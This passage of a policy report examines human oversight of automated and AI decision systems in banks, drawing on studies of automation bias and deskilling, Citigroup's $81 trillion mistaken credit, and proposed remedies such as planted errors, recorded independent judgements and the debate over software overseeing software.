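*Ironies of Automation* is mostly argument, but later studies support parts of it. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation turned off. Most could still handle the controls well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognizing failed instruments. This suggests that bank staff could struggle to take over from automated systems, because their work is almost all mental.

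Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain some of the fall. No comparable measurement of loan officers or fraud analysts seems to exist.

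### Experiments on people working with AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) repeats the analysis continuously, using AI agents to find papers and extract their results. In October 2026 it put the shortfall at 0.35 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.52. If the better party scores 80 points on average and scores have a standard deviation of 10, the combination scores about 76.5. The two ranges overlap, so the new estimate doesn't show that teamwork has become worse. AI agents did nearly all the work, so some of the extracted figures may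 be wrong.

These averages use a demanding standard, since a bank in a crisis doesn't know whether its staff or its model would do better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI usually beat people working alone. They also found that adding AI improved results by 0.46 standard deviations when the people were better than the AI, but adding people worsened results by 0.54 when the AI was better.

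That gives some hope for a crisis. In an earlier example, a fraud filter's accuracy on first online orders fell from 95% to 60% while analysts stayed at 85%. Analysts who reviewed the filter's decisions might have made them worse before the drop, and could improve them afterwards. But they would first have to realize that the filter had become unreliable, and the experiments weren't designed to test how quickly people notice such a change.

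*Confirmation bias* (2025) tests reviewers more directly, in two studies where people judged answers from an AI system they knew was usually but not always right. No review method was clearly better overall. Showing people arguments for both possible answers helped when the AI was wrong. Letting them research the question online made them more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. An analyst who has already seen a payment labeled "probably fraud" may likewise search the customer's history for signs of fraud.

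Telling people whether their decisions were right may help them work with AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzes the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Combinations of people and AI did somewhat better in experiments that provided this feedback. Explanations of the AI's reasoning were associated with better results when people also got feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. These comparisons are between different experiments, so something other than feedback could explain the differences. Lenders would also struggle to apply the finding, because a loan officer may wait months to learn whether she was right.

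### Citigroup's $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a *Financial Times* report published in the Irish Times, describes what happened. In mid-March, a sanctions filter had blocked four payments totalling $280 to an account in Brazil. Staff soon cleared the payments, but they remained stuck. The bank's technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field already contained 15 zeros, and the employee didn't delete them.

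A second employee checked the entry and missed the error. A third noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the entry went through, and Citigroup reversed the entry several hours later. No money left the bank. Citigroup said that it could not have executed a payment of that size, and that its preventative controls would have stopped any money leaving (Estrada, 2025, *Citi’s $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*).

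Requiring a second signature makes it harder for one dishonest employee to move money, and it catches some honest mistakes. How many it catches depends on whether the second person checks the entries. If each person independently misses 5% of errors, 0.25% get past both. If the second person trusts the first and approves half the entries without looking, the share rises to about 2.6%.

In Skitka's later experiment, pairs of people were just as likely as individuals to follow wrong instructions and to miss events that the aid had missed. Similarly, in 2020, three people at Citigroup approved a mistaken payment of about $900 million to creditors of the cosmetics company Revlon after all three misunderstood the payment screen in the same way.

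The employee who caught the $81 trillion credit saw its effect on the balances, while the two before him had dealt with the entry itself. A bank can deliberately give its reviewers different information by having the second person type the amount from the original instruction, without seeing the first entry, and having software compare the two. Software should also automatically reject absurd amounts, such as this credit, which was more than 30 times Citigroup's total assets.

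Citigroup concluded that it should eliminate manual processes. That would prevent this kind of slip, but staff used the manual screen because the automated route was stuck. The bank had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024, down from 13 in 2023. Banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so there is no full public count for comparison.

### Measures and the evidence for them

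Each cause suggests a remedy, but almost none of the evidence comes from banks.

| Cause | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of practice | Regular cases without the software | Indirect, from pilots and doctors |
| Inattention to rare errors | Planted errors with immediate feedback | Good in visual search |
| Automation bias | A judgement recorded before the software's is shown | Mixed |
| No authority or reward for stopping | Protected authority, and reviews of decision quality | Some for accountability, none found for protection |
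| Fatigue and overload | Trained reserves and rotation | Indirect |
| Rubber-stamping that nobody notices | Tracking of override rates | None found that tracking alone improves decisions |

**Regular manual cases.** Bainbridge suggested letting plant operators take manual control for a short period in each shift. A bank could give every analyst a few alerts a day without the fraud score, and every loan officer a few applications without the model's estimate. The studies of pilots and doctors suggest that unused skills fade, but they didn't test how much practice would preserve them.

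**Planted errors.** Suppose a reviewer checks 200 automated decisions a day, two of which are wrong. If the bank adds ten decisions it knows are wrong, the share of errors rises from 1% to almost 6%, and she has 5% more work. After 20 days the bank has 200 test results. If she caught 160 of the planted errors, the true rate at which she catches them is probably between 74% and 86%.

Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. The bank can reduce that risk by telling staff that it plants errors and revealing each one as soon as they have decided. Software must also stop planted cases from affecting real customers. The tests can still include only mistakes that somebody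 has thought of.

EthicAI's *Response to Consultation*, a comment on the Financial Stability Board's June draft, recommends that reviewers of critical decisions form their own judgement before seeing the software's answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this approach with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded an opinion first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether the AI was right or wrong. This independence helps only if the reviewer's own judgement is good.

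It also takes longer. If an analyst needs ten minutes to form her own view and three to confirm the filter's, a team of 14 can handle 588 alerts a day with the first method and 1,960 with the second. In a surge, the bank should keep the slower method for large payments and decisions it can't reverse. The Financial Stability Board mentions confidence scores as another aid against automation bias, but those may mislead reviewers most in a crisis. For example, the flood volunteer's 99.8% fraud probability would have looked very convincing to a reviewer.

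**Protected authority to stop.** Halting a payment system causes immediate, visible trouble, but the loss it prevents may never be known. EthicAI wants reviewers to be independent of commercial targets and protected from retaliation when they disagree with a system. This is sensible, but there seems to be no study of whether such protection makes bank staff stop faulty systems sooner. There is some evidence that accountability helps. In another flight-simulator study, Skitka and colleagues (2000) found less automation bias among people who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. People accountable for their speed would not have had the same reason to double-check, so a fraud team's targets should include the quality of its decisions.

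**Staffing for surges.** In the earlier example, a bank with 14 fraud analysts suddenly needs 74. It could train 60 people from other departments as a reserve, each checking alerts for half a day a month. This practice would take up the equivalent of about one and a half full-time jobs, and each person would see ten to twenty alerts a month. People who only watch a system should also rotate about every half hour. The evidence for a reserve is indirect, though the simulation of Brazilian payments showed how much depends on having enough analysts at the right time.

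Many banks are moving toward smaller workforces. The Business Times reported in May 2026 that HSBC was considering about 20,000 job cuts on the assumption that AI would let it shrink its middle and back offices. Standard Chartered planned to cut more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030. But the European Banking Authority wants people to check AI credit assessments at several points in a chain of automated steps, not only at the end. A bank that plans to cut staff and add these checks should work out who will do the checking on its busiest day.

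**Tracking override rates.** The Financial Stability Board suggests investigating staff who approve nearly everything or override so often that the system must be unsuitable. But the override rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are overriding the right decisions. If two reviewers each see 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and each override 50, one could have caught every error and the other none.

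| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| System's errors corrected | 40 | 5 |
| Correct decisions changed | 10 | 45 |
| Errors remaining | 20 | 90 |

Without any review there would have been 50 errors, so reviewer B makes things worse. The bank can tell the two reviewers apart only by comparing their decisions with the right answers, which it knows immediately for errors it has planted. A sudden fall in overrides while the queue is growing is reason enough for a check, because staff may have stopped looking at the cases.

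### Whether software can oversee software

The Institute of International Finance, which represents large banks and other financial firms, thinks regulators expect too much human checking. Its *Response to Consultation* asks the Financial Stability Board to replace "human oversight" with "human accountability and effective oversight". The Institute argues that automated checks could be enough for lower-risk uses. For example, one AI system could judge another's output, or a bank could compare one model's results with those of a different model. People would remain responsible but could spend their time on riskier cases.

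The Institute adds that AI may become better than people at watching for rare events, and the research on attention supports this view. In its member survey for the first half of 2026, 81% of firms already used AI to automate or support the governance of AI models, although "support" could mean much less than replacing a reviewer.

The volume of decisions also supports the Institute's view. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* notes that an agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. One option is to have people review rules instead of individual decisions. At the bank whose analysts approve every card-fraud rule an agent drafts, the monitoring systems handle more than 80 million signals a day. The Asian Banker reports that the agent has helped cut fraud losses by over 20%.

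The Board's draft suggests that a bank could continue a service manually if a supplier fails. EthicAI, which sells independent assessments of AI, objects that nobody has asked whether staff will still be able to do the work after years of relying on AI. Changing suppliers wouldn't restore that skill. If many banks use the same few suppliers, their staff could also lose the skill at the same time, and all the banks would need it on the same day.

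The two largely agree on the facts. The Institute itself says that manual replacement may be unrealistic for high-volume automation, because banks "understandably" don't hold that capacity in reserve. It would rely on moving to another supplier. That could work when one supplier's computers fail, but it would help much less in a recession that makes every supplier's model unreliable.

Automated checking has the same weakness. Suppose a credit model gets 2% of applications wrong and a second model catches 90% of those errors, so 0.2% of applications are still wrong. After a lockdown, the first model gets 10% wrong. If the second model was trained on the same old records, it might catch only 20% of the errors, leaving 8% of applications wrong, which is forty times the earlier rate.

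A bank could test the Institute's claim by planting errors in decisions from spring 2020 and having them reviewed by staff alone, by an automated checker alone, and by staff using the checker. It should count the errors each misses, separately for ordinary and crisis cases. If the checker does as well as staff on both, the bank has good grounds to rely on it for that use. If it matches staff only on ordinary cases, staff need to take over when a crisis trigger goes off.

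EthicAI's proposed "AI-off" drills would test the other claim. For half a day, staff handle a sample of real cases without AI, and the bank records their speed and mistakes. If the results get worse each year, staff are losing the skill. The bank should also time a real switch to another supplier before relying on one. These exercises cost money, and the Institute already complains that increasingly extreme cyber scenarios draw attention from basic security work, so a bank might start with the services its customers need most.

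The law may limit the choice for some decisions. According to EthicAI, Britain's data protection regulator said in draft guidance in March 2026 that human involvement counts as meaningful only if someone with the power to change the outcome reviews every decision before it takes effect. A lender that lets software check small loans would have to treat any significant decisions about those loans as fully automated, and would still need staff to reconsider them when applicants ask.
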